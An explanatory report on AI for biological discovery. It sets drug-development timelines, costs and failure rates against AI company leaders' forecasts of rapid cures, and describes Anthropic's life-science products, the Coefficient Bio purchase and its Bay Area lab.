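# AI for biological discovery as a route to new medicines: the AI companies' case and its critics

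## How a biological finding becomes a medicine

AI for biological discovery is the use of artificial intelligence to learn how living things work and to turn that knowledge into treatments. It includes predicting a protein's shape, proposing which protein a drug should act on, and designing the drug itself. The leaders of several AI companies expect this work to make most major diseases curable or preventable within about a decade. Many biologists, doctors and drug makers expect much slower progress. Judging between these views requires some knowledge of how a laboratory finding becomes a drug that doctors can prescribe, how long each step takes, and where most candidate drugs fail.

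### From target to approval

Almost all drugs work by changing what some protein in the body does. Researchers call the molecule a drug acts on, usually a protein, its target. As *Improving the odds of drug development success through human genomics* explains, a target has to play a causal role in the disease and be something a drug can affect.

It is hard to establish that a protein linked to a disease helps cause it. Suppose researchers studying a chronic kidney disease find unusually high levels of one protein in patients' kidneys. The protein may be driving the damage. It may also be a by-product of the damage, in which case a drug that blocks it will do nothing, or part of the body's attempt at repair, in which case the drug will make patients worse. Researchers try to tell these cases apart by switching off the gene for the protein in cells and animals, and by checking whether people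 born with a weak version of the gene get the disease less often. This evidence can make a causal role more or less likely, but only a trial in patients can settle the question.

If the target looks good, the team searches for a molecule that attaches to it and changes its activity. For a conventional pill, that can mean testing many thousands of compounds in a wet lab, a laboratory for physical experiments with cells and chemicals. The hit rate, the share of compounds that show the wanted activity, is usually low. For an antibody or other protein drug, the team looks for a protein binder, a protein that attaches tightly to the target.

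A hit is still far from a drug. It may bind weakly, attach to a dozen other proteins, break down in the liver within minutes, or never reach the kidney. Chemists repeatedly make and test variants, but a change that improves one property often worsens another. When a variant is good enough in every respect, it goes into preclinical work, which means testing it in cells and animals before giving it to people. The team looks for signs of benefit in animals with a condition resembling the disease, and for harm in more than one species.

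In the United States, the company then asks the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the medicines regulator, for permission to start human trials. *Exploring regulatory flexibility to create novel incentives to optimize drug discovery* describes the usual sequence of trials. A Phase 1 trial gives the drug to 20 to 80 people to learn about safety, dose and side effects. A Phase 2 trial looks for first signs of benefit in 100 to 300 people. Phase 3 trials compare the drug with existing treatments in a large group. They often run on several continents at once, according to *D3 Receptor-Targeted Cariprazine*, an account of how one psychiatric drug reached patients. If the results hold up, the company submits everything to the FDA for review.

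The best public figures for each stage come from Sertkaya, Beleche and colleagues (2024), in *Costs of Drug Development and Research and Development Intensity in the US*. They worked from FDA records, trial registries and actual trial contracts covering 2000 to 2018. Their averages across all diseases, in 2018 dollars, are these:

| Stage | Length | Patients per trial | Trials per drug | Cash cost per drug |
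|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preclinical work | 31 months | none | n/a | $11.8 million |
| Phase 1 | 28 months | 51 | 2 | $7.1 million |
| Phase 2 | 34 months | 235 | 2 | $21.0 million |
| Phase 3 | 38 months | 630 | 3 | $89.3 million |
| FDA review | 16 months | none | n/a | $2.6 million |

An average drug therefore needs roughly 2,500 trial participants before approval, about three quarters of them in Phase 3. Because the phases overlap, the time from the start of Phase 1 to approval is about seven years on these figures, less than the sum of the rows.

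Newer figures are higher. Brian O'Dwyer, an executive at IQVIA, which runs trials for drug makers, reports in *Clinical Trials Day and the Changing Equation of R&D Success* (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026) that clinical development took 10 years in 2025, up from 8.9 in 2024, and that enrolling patients took 16.3 months, up from 14.9. The gaps between one trial and the next grew by three months, according to the IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026). IQVIA and Sertkaya's team measure differently, which explains part of the difference between seven years and ten. By either measure, human testing takes up most of the time a company needs to develop one drug, which *Need for NAMs* (Filipova, Boomgaarden and colleagues, 2026) cites as more than 13 years on average.

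### What a drug costs

Published estimates of the cost of developing a new drug differ by a factor of ten or more, mostly because they count different things. Sertkaya and colleagues give three totals. A company spends $172.7 million in cash, on average, on one drug that succeeds, including studies after approval. Adding the cost of drugs that fail brings the average to $515.8 million. Adding the cost of capital, the return investors could have earned elsewhere during the wait (assumed to be 11% a year), brings it to $879.3 million.

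The early stages' share of the cost depends on which total is used. To include failures, Sertkaya and colleagues divide each stage's cost by the chance that a drug entering that stage will reach the market. They put that chance at 8.5% for preclinical work, so a company pays for about twelve preclinical projects to get one approved drug, which raises the preclinical cost from $11.8 million to nearly $140 million. Preclinical work is 6.8% of the total without failures and 27% with them. It rises to 40% when the cost of capital is also included, because money spent early is tied up longest. *Changing R&D models in research-based pharmaceutical companies* reports a 2010 estimate that discovery and preclinical work made up 33% of the cost with failures included. These early-stage numbers are the least certain in the field because companies publish little about them, and Sertkaya and colleagues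 had to infer theirs from a ratio in an earlier study.

The cost is even higher at the largest companies. Deloitte's *Navigating the GLP-1 boom* (2026) estimates that the top 20 firms spent an average of $2.67 billion per drug in 2025, including the cost of failures, up from $2.23 billion in 2024. Deloitte starts from these firms' total spending on research and development, while Sertkaya and colleagues build their estimate up from the cost of each trial patient.

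### How often drugs succeed, and why they fail

The most recent full set of success rates by phase comes from Chancellor (2024), in *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?*, a white paper from the data company Citeline. It covers 10,954 programmes between 2014 and 2023, where a programme is one drug in development for one disease. Of the programmes in Phase 1, 47.3% moved on to Phase 2. The rate was 28.0% for Phase 2, 55.0% for Phase 3 and 91.8% for regulatory review. Multiplied together:

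0.473 × 0.280 × 0.550 × 0.918 ≈ 0.067

About 6.7% of drugs that enter human trials reach the market. Out of 1,000, about 473 get through Phase 1, 132 through Phase 2 and 73 through Phase 3, and regulators approve 67.

Earlier editions of the same analysis put the overall success rate at 10.4% in 2014, 9.6% in 2016 and 7.9% in 2021. The fall is less serious than it looks. The Phase 1 rate dropped from over 75% in 2006–08 to below 40% in 2021–23, but Chancellor attributes much of this to companies looking for signs of benefit in Phase 1 and stopping weak drugs before the expensive later trials. Companies have also crowded into cancer, where only 4.7% of drugs succeed, compared with 19.1% for blood diseases. But the rates for Phases 2 and 3 fell too, and Phase 3 failures are the costliest. Roland (2026) writes in *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal* that industry-wide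 success rates in IQVIA's separate data did not change in 2025.

There is no agreed industry average. The phase rates that Sertkaya and colleagues took from older literature multiply to about 12.5% from Phase 1 to approval, nearly double Citeline's figure. *Benchmarking R&D success rates of leading pharmaceutical companies* (Schuhmacher, Hinder and colleagues, 2025) criticises the usual phase-by-phase method as biased and recommends counting drugs going in and approvals coming out. Anyone who compares a new group of drugs with the industry can therefore make the group look better or worse by choosing a different benchmark.

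The reasons for failure are more stable. Carpenter, Lauffenburger, Franklin and colleagues (2016), in *Failure of Investigational Drugs in Late-Stage Clinical Development*, followed 640 new drugs that entered Phase 3 or equivalent trials between 1998 and 2008. Of these, 344 failed:

- 57% because they did not work well enough
- 17% because of safety problems
- 22% for commercial or other reasons, such as a bankruptcy
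- 5% for reasons the researchers could not find

A later count, reported in *Drug Development and the Use of Induced Pluripotent Stem Cell-Derived Cardiomyocytes*, also included Phase 2. Of the 174 failures from 2013 to 2015 for which companies had given a reason, 52% were due to lack of benefit, 24% to safety, and most of the rest to strategic or commercial reasons.

Nearly all of these drugs had looked promising in animals. The predictive validity of a model system, such as a mouse or a cell culture, is how well its results forecast results in patients. Filipova and colleagues argue that animals have poor predictive validity. Their review of six decades of studies found that about 91% of drugs entering trials in the 2010s failed, much as in the 1960s, and that biological causes accounted for about 77% of failures. Several of the authors disclose that they belong to groups that oppose animal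 testing or develop alternatives. The figures fit the other sources, but inferring poor predictive validity from them requires caution because every drug in the sample had already passed its animal tests. The sample therefore cannot show how many useless or dangerous drugs those tests stopped.

How much AI can help depends largely on why drugs fail. Sometimes too little of the molecule reaches its target. Often, acting on the target does not treat the disease, so a better molecule would fail too. *Improving the odds of drug development success through human genomics* reports that failure rates are highest for drugs against proteins that no earlier drug has acted on, and for poorly understood diseases such as Alzheimer's. If better targets doubled the Phase 2 success rate and nothing else changed, the overall success rate would also double, from 6.7% to about 13%. Finding molecules twice as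 fast, with the same chance of success, would not change the overall rate.

### Three kinds of AI

The first kind is the specialised model, which developers train on biological data such as protein sequences, chemical measurements or readings of gene activity. The best-known example is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting a protein's three-dimensional shape. Other models design protein binders or estimate whether a compound will dissolve, last in the blood or damage the liver. These models mainly help researchers find and improve a molecule. A more ambitious type, the virtual cell, is meant to predict how a cell will respond to a change nobody has tested. Developers train it on perturbation data, which are measurements of how cells change when researchers switch off a gene or add a drug. A virtual cell that worked would help researchers choose a target, and perhaps help with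 preclinical work.

General language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are used in biology as AI agents. An agent plans and carries out a multi-step task, using software tools, with little human direction. It might read several thousand papers on kidney disease, analyse a genetic database, run a specialised model on the proteins that stand out, and return a ranked list of targets with reasons. Agents therefore most directly affect the choice of target. They can also draft documents at any later stage, such as a trial plan or an application to the regulator.

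In an AI-directed robotic laboratory, machines move liquids, grow cells and take measurements, while a model uses the results of each experiment to choose the next. This speeds up the cycle of making and testing molecules, as well as cell-based preclinical work. It does much less for animal studies that have to run for months. Developers increasingly combine these laboratories with agents and specialised models, so that an agent gets designs from the models and sends the best ones to the robots.

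So far, drug companies have used AI more to design molecules than to find targets. Roland found that, among the small companies' AI programmes that IQVIA vetted for its analysis of trial results, the largest share used AI to design a molecule, typically against a known target. A smaller share used it to find the target, and a handful did both. According to O'Dwyer, companies also use AI in the trials themselves, to set up studies, find suitable patients and handle data. AI that diagnoses patients or reads their scans is a separate field, because it helps doctors care for patients and does not produce new drugs.

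### Where the two sides part

Both sides agree that AI helps the early stages of drug development, but they disagree about how much that shortens or improves the whole process. Optimists expect AI to speed up the search for molecules, to explain disease well enough that researchers can pick better targets and fewer drugs fail, and to help shorten trials. Sceptics answer that the early stages take less time than the later ones, that most drugs fail because nobody can yet predict what they will do in a patient, and that faster design alone changes neither fact. At the 2025 pace, a drug that entered Phase 1 today would finish clinical development around the end of 2036, however quickly AI had found it. Industry-wide figures do not yet support the optimists. Deloitte finds that the savings promised from AI have not arrived at scale, and its press release, *Weight loss drugs boom drives pharma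 R&D returns*, adds that AI has probably helped to push up the cost per drug. Deloitte blames scattered pilot projects, an explanation that serves its interests as a consultancy. Industry-wide figures are also slow to reflect change, because most drugs now in late trials were begun before the current AI models existed.

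## The AI companies' case for rapid cures

The most detailed argument for rapid cures is in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an October 2024 essay by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Amodei earlier worked in biology and neuroscience. Other AI leaders have made similar predictions, but mostly in a few sentences on stage or on television. Amodei's later statements are largely shortened versions of the essay, so anyone who wants to check the reasoning behind the forecast has to start with the essay.

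### The AI that Amodei assumes

The essay is about what happens after "powerful AI" arrives, by which Amodei means a model smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, including biology. It can do anything a person can do through a computer, such as ordering materials or directing an experiment, and it can work alone on a task for weeks. It has no body, but it can control laboratory robots or tell people what to do. Millions of copies run at once, each at 10 to 100 times human speed. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

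In the essay, Amodei assumes rather than argues that such a system will exist. He thought it could come as early as 2026 but might take much longer. His forecast of 5 to 10 years starts when the system arrives, a condition that shorter versions of the forecast usually leave out.

### Where more intelligence helps

Economists ask how much more a business would produce with one more worker or machine. The answer depends on what is scarce. In Amodei's example, an air force that has run out of planes gains little from more pilots. He proposes asking the same question about intelligence. The term "marginal returns to intelligence" refers to how much faster a task goes when people apply more intelligence to it and nothing else changes.

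Five things on his list can hold a task back however much intelligence is available:

- The outside world moves at its own speed. Growing cells can take days or weeks, animal experiments take months, and one experiment often has to finish before anyone can plan the next.
- Data may be missing. Particle physicists have plenty of theories and too few measurements to choose between them, and being cleverer would not help them much.
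- Some systems are so complex or chaotic that even a vastly better mind could predict them only slightly further ahead.
- People and institutions set limits, such as the legal requirements on clinical trials.
- Physical laws are absolute.

Amodei thinks the main obstacles in biology are slow experiments, poor data and complexity, and that rules and bureaucracy become important once a drug reaches human trials. He complains about the quality of the data more than the quantity. He used to measure proteins by mass spectrometry, which produces huge amounts of data but does not show which type of cell, or which part of the cell, a protein came from.

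A sceptic could agree with nearly all of this, but Amodei differs over how long the limits last. He argues that many of them are themselves research problems. A good enough biologist might invent a cell-culture test that replaces some slow animal experiments, and better instruments would improve poor data. In his view, intelligence makes little difference at first but gradually overcomes most of the obstacles, though never physical laws.

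Amodei has in mind a virtual biologist that designs experiments, gets robots or people to run them, and invents new ways of measuring things. This is his reply to biologists who say AI can analyse data but cannot produce better data. He says people who hear his argument most often misunderstand it by picturing a data-analysis tool.

### A few great discoveries

The essay's most important factual claim is Amodei's estimate that major discoveries, made at a rate of roughly one a year, have driven more than half of all progress in biology. Most of his examples are tools or techniques that let researchers measure or change something they previously could not. They include genome sequencing, new kinds of microscope, CRISPR (a method for editing genes), optogenetics (making a nerve cell fire by shining light on it), mRNA vaccines, and CAR-T therapy, in which doctors reprogramme a patient's immune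 cells to attack cancer.

He then claims that such discoveries could come ten times as fast, or faster, if there were many more talented and creative researchers. He gives several reasons:

- A tiny number of people make these discoveries, often the same people repeatedly, which suggests skill more than luck or sheer quantity of experiments.
- Many discoveries could have come years earlier. Biologists knew of CRISPR in bacteria from the 1980s but took another 25 years to see that they could use it to edit genes.
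- The successful projects were often small, and few people expected much of them, so money was probably not the main constraint.
- Most of the discoveries do not depend on one another, so many teams could pursue them at once.

At one major discovery a year, biologists would take 50 to 100 years to make 50 to 100 discoveries, but at ten a year they would take 5 to 10 years. Amodei calls the result the "compressed 21st century".

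The evidence for the tenfold figure is thin. Amodei gives no source for his estimates of one discovery a year and the share of progress these discoveries account for, and he qualifies both with "perhaps" and "arguably". Scientists who make several great discoveries may be unusually able, but a first success also brings money, equipment and good students. At least part of the 25-year delay with CRISPR was spent waiting for data, because researchers worked out that the odd repeated sequences in bacterial DNA belonged to an immune system only after others had sequenced enough viruses to reveal the match.

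Even if the tenfold figure is right, the conclusion also depends on the rest of biology speeding up as much. Amodei says everything else "mostly follows" from the major discoveries. If those discoveries instead accounted for half of all progress, and the other half continued at its present speed, overall progress would be 5.5 times as fast, and ten years would bring 55 years' worth.

Progress would be much slower if each advance had to go through discovery and then routine follow-up, and AI sped up only the discovery. If each stage now takes a year, making discovery ten times as fast cuts the total from 24 months to a little over 13, so ten years would bring only about 18 years of progress. The essay's forecast therefore depends on AI speeding up the routine work as well, which is why the virtual biologist matters so much to the argument.

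Amodei does not expect progress a hundred times as fast, because some experiments have to follow one another and each takes a fixed time. If a project needs four rounds of a six-month animal study, those rounds will take at least two years, however intelligent the AI is. AI could reduce the number of rounds by choosing better experiments, and it could run many projects at once. He is open to the idea of a thousand years of progress in 5 to 10 years but very sceptical of a hundred years in one.

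### What the essay predicts for each disease

Amodei does not predict a cure for everything. His forecasts, for 5 to 10 years after powerful AI arrives, vary a good deal from one disease to another:

| Disease | Forecast | Likely exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Infectious disease | Reliable prevention and treatment of nearly all of it | Fast-evolving strains, such as drug-resistant hospital bacteria |
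| Cancer | Possible falls of 95% or more in both cases and deaths | Some rare, difficult cancers |
| Genetic disease | Prevention by embryo screening, and cures by gene editing | Conditions affecting a large share of the body's cells |
| Alzheimer's | Prevention, perhaps by fairly simple means | Damage that patients already have |
| Heart disease, diabetes, autoimmune disease | Improved treatment | None given |
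| Mental illness | Probable cures for most of it | Conditions rooted in the brain's structure, which may be harder |

He also expects human lifespans to double, to about 150 years, though he adds that nobody could confirm this within the decade.

He writes that the list is "not based on any rigorous methodology" and will almost certainly be wrong in its details. When discussing mental illness, he notes that he is not an expert in psychiatry. He expects the benefits to take time to spread, with perhaps half of the health gains reaching even the poorest countries within 5 to 10 years.

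Some of the forecasts, including the one for cancer, extend past trends. Amodei notes that cancer death rates have been falling by about 2% a year, and infers that human science is already on course to eliminate most cancer this century. A steady 2% annual fall compounds to 64% over 50 years and 87% over 100. Reaching his figure of 95% would take nearly 150 years. Some of the past decline also came from people giving up smoking, not from new treatments. His forecast requires AI to do better than the trend, which he may well expect, since he also hopes for drugs that stop tumours at the earliest stage.

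### From the essay to the share offering

Amodei repeated the forecast in a November 2025 interview with the CBS television programme *60 Minutes*. He said that AI working with leading scientists could make medical progress ten times as fast and might help find cures for most cancers, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's article *Anthropic CEO预言：癌症、心脏病等或在10年内成为历史* (2026). In an interview with the columnist Ross Douthat, quoted in the blog post *Dario probably doesn't believe in superintelligence*, he doubted that a "Machine God" would always do much better than 100 million geniuses, and he has not claimed that ever-greater intelligence would keep bringing cures sooner.

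In August 2026 Amodei said the fairest criticism of AI companies, including his own, was that they had not delivered, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei admits AI companies have not delivered on their promises*. That month he also wrote on social media that the companies could best persuade sceptics by actually curing cancer. He added that saying AI will cure cancer had become a cliché and that most people found it deceptive. 박 (2026) quotes these remarks in *앤트로픽 CEO "암·알츠하이머 10년내 과거 유물 될 것"*, a Korean news article.

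By late September, Anthropic's CEO was again forecasting that AI could help cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. *Anthropic CEO says AI could cure most major diseases within next decade* (Mion, 2026) reported the forecast alongside news that Claude had found a molecular machine that might be useful for editing genes.

On 26 October, Anthropic filed a prospectus to sell shares to the public (*Form S-1 Registration Statement*, 2026). The prospectus's wording on disease is careful. Turner (2026), in *Anthropic is not pitching Normal Technology*, quotes the company's belief that AI will greatly accelerate biology and medicine, "potentially curing" cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease, rare genetic diseases and the major infectious diseases. The quoted passage does not say when these cures might come.

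Two weeks later, on 10 November, Anthropic made a less cautious claim in a 42-minute video for investors. It released the video on the day it began a tour to raise $64 billion, according to Deutscher (2026) in *Anthropic launches IPO roadshow with $64B fundraising goal*. In the video, Amodei said of cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness that "these will be relics of the past in, I think, less than a decade". TechSpot's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei uses IPO pitch to promise AI will eliminate cancer* (2026) and *Disease relics*, a blog post by Reece (2026) from the day of the release, both include the same quotation. *Can AI cure cancer?* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Germany's Karl Lauterbach was among those who called the timeline impossible.

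In 2024 Amodei thought his whole list might come true in 7 to 12 years, between late 2031 and late 2036, if powerful AI arrived early. The video's deadline falls at the end of that range, but he now promises more, and on different conditions. In the essay he forecast better treatment for heart disease, while in the video he says it will disappear. He also expected in the essay that Alzheimer's would be prevented, but warned that existing damage may be very hard to reverse, in which case many people who now have the disease would still have it. The video's "less than a decade" runs from the day of the video, which makes sense only if powerful AI has already arrived or will arrive very soon. Elsewhere in the video he did attach a condition, telling investors that AI could bring "an age of miracles" if "we do this right", in TechSpot's transcription.

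### What Hassabis and OpenAI's leaders predict

Demis Hassabis leads Google DeepMind, which built AlphaFold, and Isomorphic Labs, a sister company that uses AI to design drugs. He made his best-known prediction on *60 Minutes* in April 2025. He said that designing a single drug takes about ten years and billions of dollars, and that AI might cut the time to months or even weeks. He added that one day "maybe we can cure all disease with the help of AI". Asked whether he meant the end of disease, he said it was within reach, "maybe within the next decade or so".

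Hassabis's claim is broader than Amodei's, since he said all disease and Amodei's essay allows for exceptions throughout, but it is worded more tentatively. Amodei imagines a general-purpose AI that does everything a biologist does, while Hassabis was speaking about much faster drug design. Faster design alone would not end disease, because it does not fix badly chosen targets. AI would also have to explain diseases well enough for researchers to choose better targets.

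OpenAI's leaders have been less specific about which diseases AI would cure and when. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said at the White House in January 2025 that AI would lead to cures at an unprecedented rate, and mentioned cancer and heart disease. In *Abundant Intelligence*, a September 2025 blog post, he wrote that with ten gigawatts of computing power AI might "figure out how to cure cancer". Altman gave no date for working out how to cure a disease or for curing patients, which requires much more work.

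At a *Wall Street Journal* event on 4 November 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, predicted major medical advances within 12 to 18 months, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI president says AI could make death a choice* (2026). The advances would include the discovery of new treatments that might even cure diseases, according to a Brazilian report of the event, Jornal 24 Horas' *IA poderá 'tornar a morte uma escolha', prevê cofundador da OpenAI* (2026). Brockman also said that AI could make death a choice, but that this would take longer. His deadline for the medical advances falls between November 2027 and May 2028, much too soon for a newly discovered drug to get through the usual trials. If he is right, the evidence by then will mostly be laboratory results and drugs that have just begun human testing.

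| Who and when | Which diseases | What is to happen | By when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, October 2024 | Most, with exceptions | Prevention, cure or better treatment | 5 to 10 years after powerful AI |
| Hassabis, April 2025 | All | Cure | Perhaps a decade or so |
| Altman, September 2025 | Cancer | AI may work out how to cure it | No date |
| Anthropic's prospectus, October 2026 | Five groups of major diseases | Potential cure | No date |
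| Brockman, 4 November 2026 | None named | Major advances, including new treatments | 12 to 18 months |
| Amodei, 10 November 2026 | Cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease, mental illness | "Relics of the past" | Under 10 years |

### Three claims that often appear as one

People who discuss these predictions often conflate the claims that AI speeds up research, that it raises the share of drugs that work, and that patients will benefit within ten years. It is consistent to accept the claim about research and reject the one about patients, as many scientists do.

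The claim about research assumes the least about AI, which only has to be good at tasks that take up a lot of researchers' time. Anthropic's life-science staff have made this case without mentioning cures. Fortune's *Anthropic announces partnerships with Allen Institute and Howard Hughes Medical Institute* (2026) describes a plan to use AI agents to analyse data, label it and coordinate work between teams, jobs that can make a project take years. Jonah Cool, who runs the company's partnerships in the field, expects agents to matter most in this unglamorous work between discoveries. This work doesn't require an AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner. A laboratory could test the claim within months by timing its projects with and without the agents.

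Raising the share of drugs that work is harder, because AI has to improve predictions about what happens in the human body. It could identify the real causes of a disease, so that researchers choose better targets, or produce cell and animal tests that better predict how drugs will act in people. Amodei hopes for both. His argument about great discoveries gives this hope some support, since better measuring tools should lead to better explanations of disease. But research could become much faster without researchers choosing better targets.

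The claim about patients requires even more, because the treatments have to work and companies have to test them, win approval, manufacture them and get them to people before the deadline. By Sertkaya and colleagues' averages, the stages from preclinical work to approval take all but five months of a decade. IQVIA's longer figure for clinical development would leave no time. Amodei answers that very effective drugs could get through trials in about a year. Unless trials become nearly that fast, the ten-year promise fails for any drug that AI has yet to discover.

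AI might benefit patients without raising the success rate of drugs in trials, by producing many more candidates. If ten times as many drugs entered trials and the same share succeeded, ten times as many would be approved. But companies would also need ten times as many trial patients, and they are already slow to enrol the ones they need.

"Relics of the past" is a stronger promise than any of these. A disease becomes a relic only when hardly anyone has it, as with smallpox. For Alzheimer's, that would mean treating people before they have symptoms and then waiting to see whether the disease appears. For any of the four diseases in the video, it would also mean reaching patients everywhere. Amodei himself estimated in 2024 that only about half of the benefits would get to the poorest countries within 5 to 10 years.

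### The promise as a reason to accept the risks

Anthropic and OpenAI also use the prospect of cures to justify building a technology that both say could be extremely dangerous. Ending most disease is the most appealing reason they give for building it.

Amodei wrote at the start of the 2024 essay that he concentrates on AI's risks because they are all that stands in the way of a very good future. *The Adolescence of Technology*, his later companion essay on the dangers, repeats that essay's definition of powerful AI, so on his account the same system could cure cancer and threaten civilisation.

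Anthropic put both possibilities to investors. In passages Turner quotes from its filing, the company says that people could misuse AI to design biological weapons, authoritarian governments could use it for surveillance and repression, and economic disruption may be greater than with earlier technologies. It also admits that guarding against such harms partly conflicts with the incentives of a for-profit company. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that the listed risks include "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the document, still thinks the company plays down the danger to sound like a normal business.

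In the 2024 essay, Amodei is less confident about jobs than about disease. He expects people to stay useful for a while by doing whatever AI does badly. In the long run, he thinks AI will become so capable and cheap that the present economic system will no longer make sense, and he has no worked-out replacement. People who lose their work would benefit from faster cures like everyone else, but they would still need an income.

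Even in Amodei's most hopeful account, cures require experiments, trials and factories, all of which take time. Job losses and cyberattacks do not depend on those steps, so if powerful AI arrives soon, some of the harm could come years before most of the medical benefit.

The companies also have a financial interest in promising cures. Experts cited in CBS News' *Anthropic is betting AI can help conquer disease* (2026) said drug discovery could be a lucrative business for Anthropic. Altman has used the hope of a cure to argue for more data centres. In *Abundant Intelligence*, he warned that with too little computing power, society would have to choose between goals such as curing cancer and giving every student a personal tutor. In 2024 Amodei wrote that Anthropic said little about AI's benefits partly because it risked sounding like propaganda, and that too much time spent "talking your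 book", or promoting one's own investments, was bad for the soul. Two years later the cures were part of a sales pitch for shares. The forecast may still be right, and Amodei held it long before there were any shares to sell, but the video is weaker evidence of what he expects than the essay, where he set out his doubts at length.

Dario Amodei also has a personal reason to want cures quickly. On 19 November, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, he told an audience in New York about a treatment that came too late for his father (Singh, 2026, *At Anthropic's $81 Billion Nasdaq Debut, Dario Amodei Spoke About His Father*).

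The same day, Amodei explained on CNBC why Anthropic would hold back. *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (Huamani, 2026) reports his comparison: AI had made it possible to drive at 200 miles an hour where the limit used to be 60, and the company might choose 90 while it worked out how to do so safely. By the reasoning of his own essay, going slower would mean more deaths, because if the 5 to 10 years begin when powerful AI arrives, every year of delay before that point puts the cures off by a year. Amodei accepts the delay because he thinks a disaster along the way could mean no cures at all.

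## What AI companies have built, bought and funded in the life sciences

Since October 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI have released products for life scientists, bought biotech start-ups and signed up large drug makers as customers. Google started earlier, through Isomorphic Labs. The companies rarely publish what they pay, so much of the spending is hard to trace. The best-known sum, for Anthropic's purchase of the start-up Coefficient Bio, comes from press reports.

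### Anthropic's products for scientists

Anthropic entered the field in October 2025 with Claude for Life Sciences, a version of its model connected to common laboratory software. At the launch, Eric Kauderer-Abrams, the company's head of life sciences, said he hoped Claude would eventually handle a sizeable share of the world's biological research (SiliconANGLE, 2025). He compared this to computer programming, where Claude was already widely used.

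A larger product, Claude Science, followed on 30 June 2026. Anthropic's *Claude Science, an AI workbench for scientists, is now available* (2026) describes how it works. A researcher asks a question in plain language, and a coordinating agent divides the work among other agents. These can search more than 60 scientific databases, run specialised biology models, and start large computing jobs on the laboratory's own machines. A reviewer agent checks the citations and calculations, and every figure comes with the code that produced it, so a colleague can repeat the analysis.

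Anthropic's examples of early use are nearly all computer work. Jérôme Lecoq, a neuroscientist at the Allen Institute, a non-profit research organisation in Seattle, has used the software to draft about ten long reviews of the scientific literature. Such a review used to take his team up to two years. Stephen Francis, who studies brain tumours at the University of California, San Francisco, reports doing genetic analyses in about a tenth of the time, and his group checked the results independently. Anthropic picked these examples, and the time saved is in the stages before a drug exists.

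The company also gives some of this software away. It offered up to $30,000 in credits to each of up to 50 Claude Science projects, or $1.5 million at most. In July it invited applications for research on rare genetic diseases, with up to $50,000 in credits for each project (Anthropic, 2026). A month later it offered scientists 10,000 year-long Claude subscriptions (Anthropic, *Expanding our support for scientists*, 2026). The standard version was free, and one with higher limits was $15 a month. Credits cost the company less than their face value if it has computing power to spare, and future customers learn the product by using them.

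Anthropic's partnerships with the Allen Institute and the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), one of the largest private funders of biomedical research in the United States, date from February 2026. Anthropic's Jonah Cool told Fortune that he chose them because other scientists rely on what they make. The Allen Institute produces detailed maps of the mouse brain, and HHMI's Janelia campus developed sensors that let researchers watch nerve cells fire. Faster work there should help many other laboratories. Cool also hopes that AI agents will help choose experiments, for instance by helping a team with a hundred ideas and money for ten pick the ten most worth running.

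*Early progress on accelerating drug development with Claude* (2026) lists six organisations that Anthropic was working with on medicines by October: BigHat Biosciences, Bristol Myers Squibb, Divergence Labs, Enveda, Generate Biomedicines and The Column Group. 龙's Chinese summary of the results, *Anthropic全面杀入AI制药*, describes a range of uses. Three of the partners use Claude to help design or improve molecules. The Column Group, an investment firm, is setting up a drug company that will run many projects with a small staff, and has used Claude to assess 45 pairings of a target with a disease. Bristol Myers Squibb uses Claude to analyse trial plans and estimate the chance that a trial will succeed.

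Enveda, whose manufacturing chemists had been spending up to 75% of their time on documents, tested Claude on document review. In 1,061 pages, Claude found all 11 problems that human reviewers had found and seven that they had missed, and the time people spent on the review fell from more than 25 hours to under three. The faster review would get a drug to patients sooner only if document review was holding up the next step.

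Safety limits on the strongest models make it harder to get help with a biological weapon, but they can also block outside researchers' legitimate work on viruses or toxins. Anthropic addresses this with a Life Sciences Verification Program, which lets organisations it trusts use its most capable models with looser limits.

### The purchase of Coefficient Bio

Anthropic bought Coefficient Bio, an eight-person start-up, in April 2026. The start-up's founders were computational biologists who had worked at Genentech, Roche's biotech company. They were building AI tools for choosing targets, designing molecules and planning trials, according to Buntz (2026) in *Anthropic says Claude can run science experiments now*.

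Two technology publications, The Information and Newcomer, reported that Anthropic paid about $400 million in shares for Coefficient Bio. Fierce Biotech's *Anthropic acquires stealth AI startup Coefficient Bio in $400M deal* cites the same figure from PitchBook, a database of private deals, but neither company had answered Fierce Biotech's questions at the time. Anthropic has since confirmed the purchase and declined to comment on the price.

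Anthropic paid $400 million for Coefficient, an eight-month-old company, or roughly $50 million per employee. The Decoder concludes that Anthropic probably wanted the people most. It also reports a 38,513% return for Dimension, an investment firm that owned about half of Coefficient, which would mean that Dimension had invested only about half a million dollars. The price therefore reflects competition for people who know both AI and drug development more than the value of any drug. Anthropic paid in shares, so the deal did not use $400 million of its cash.

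### The Bay Area laboratory

On 18 September 2026 Reuters reported that Anthropic had built a wet lab in the San Francisco Bay Area. Ya Libnan's reprint, *Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab as it ramps AI drug program* (2026), gives the fullest account. Two people familiar with the matter described the laboratory, and Kauderer-Abrams confirmed it. SynBioBeta's *Anthropic Is Hiring Biologists, Building Wet Labs, and Betting Big* had already covered the company's laboratory plans after a conference in May.

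Kauderer-Abrams compared the arrangement to that of an ordinary biotech company, which does some experiments itself and pays other laboratories to do the rest. A spokesperson added that the laboratory was not specifically for drug discovery and declined to say more. Anthropic also told Reuters that it was not "competing with pharma and biotech companies" (quoted in Deutscher, 2026, *Anthropic opens AI-powered biology research lab*).

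The laboratory has so far produced basic biology rather than medicines, which fits the spokesperson's description. Its first announced result was an enzyme system in the same broad area as CRISPR, and some scientists thought Anthropic had oversold it. Anthropic also lists the first three-dimensional structure of a vault particle from a prokaryote, the group of simple organisms that includes bacteria. Vault particles are large, hollow structures found in many cells.

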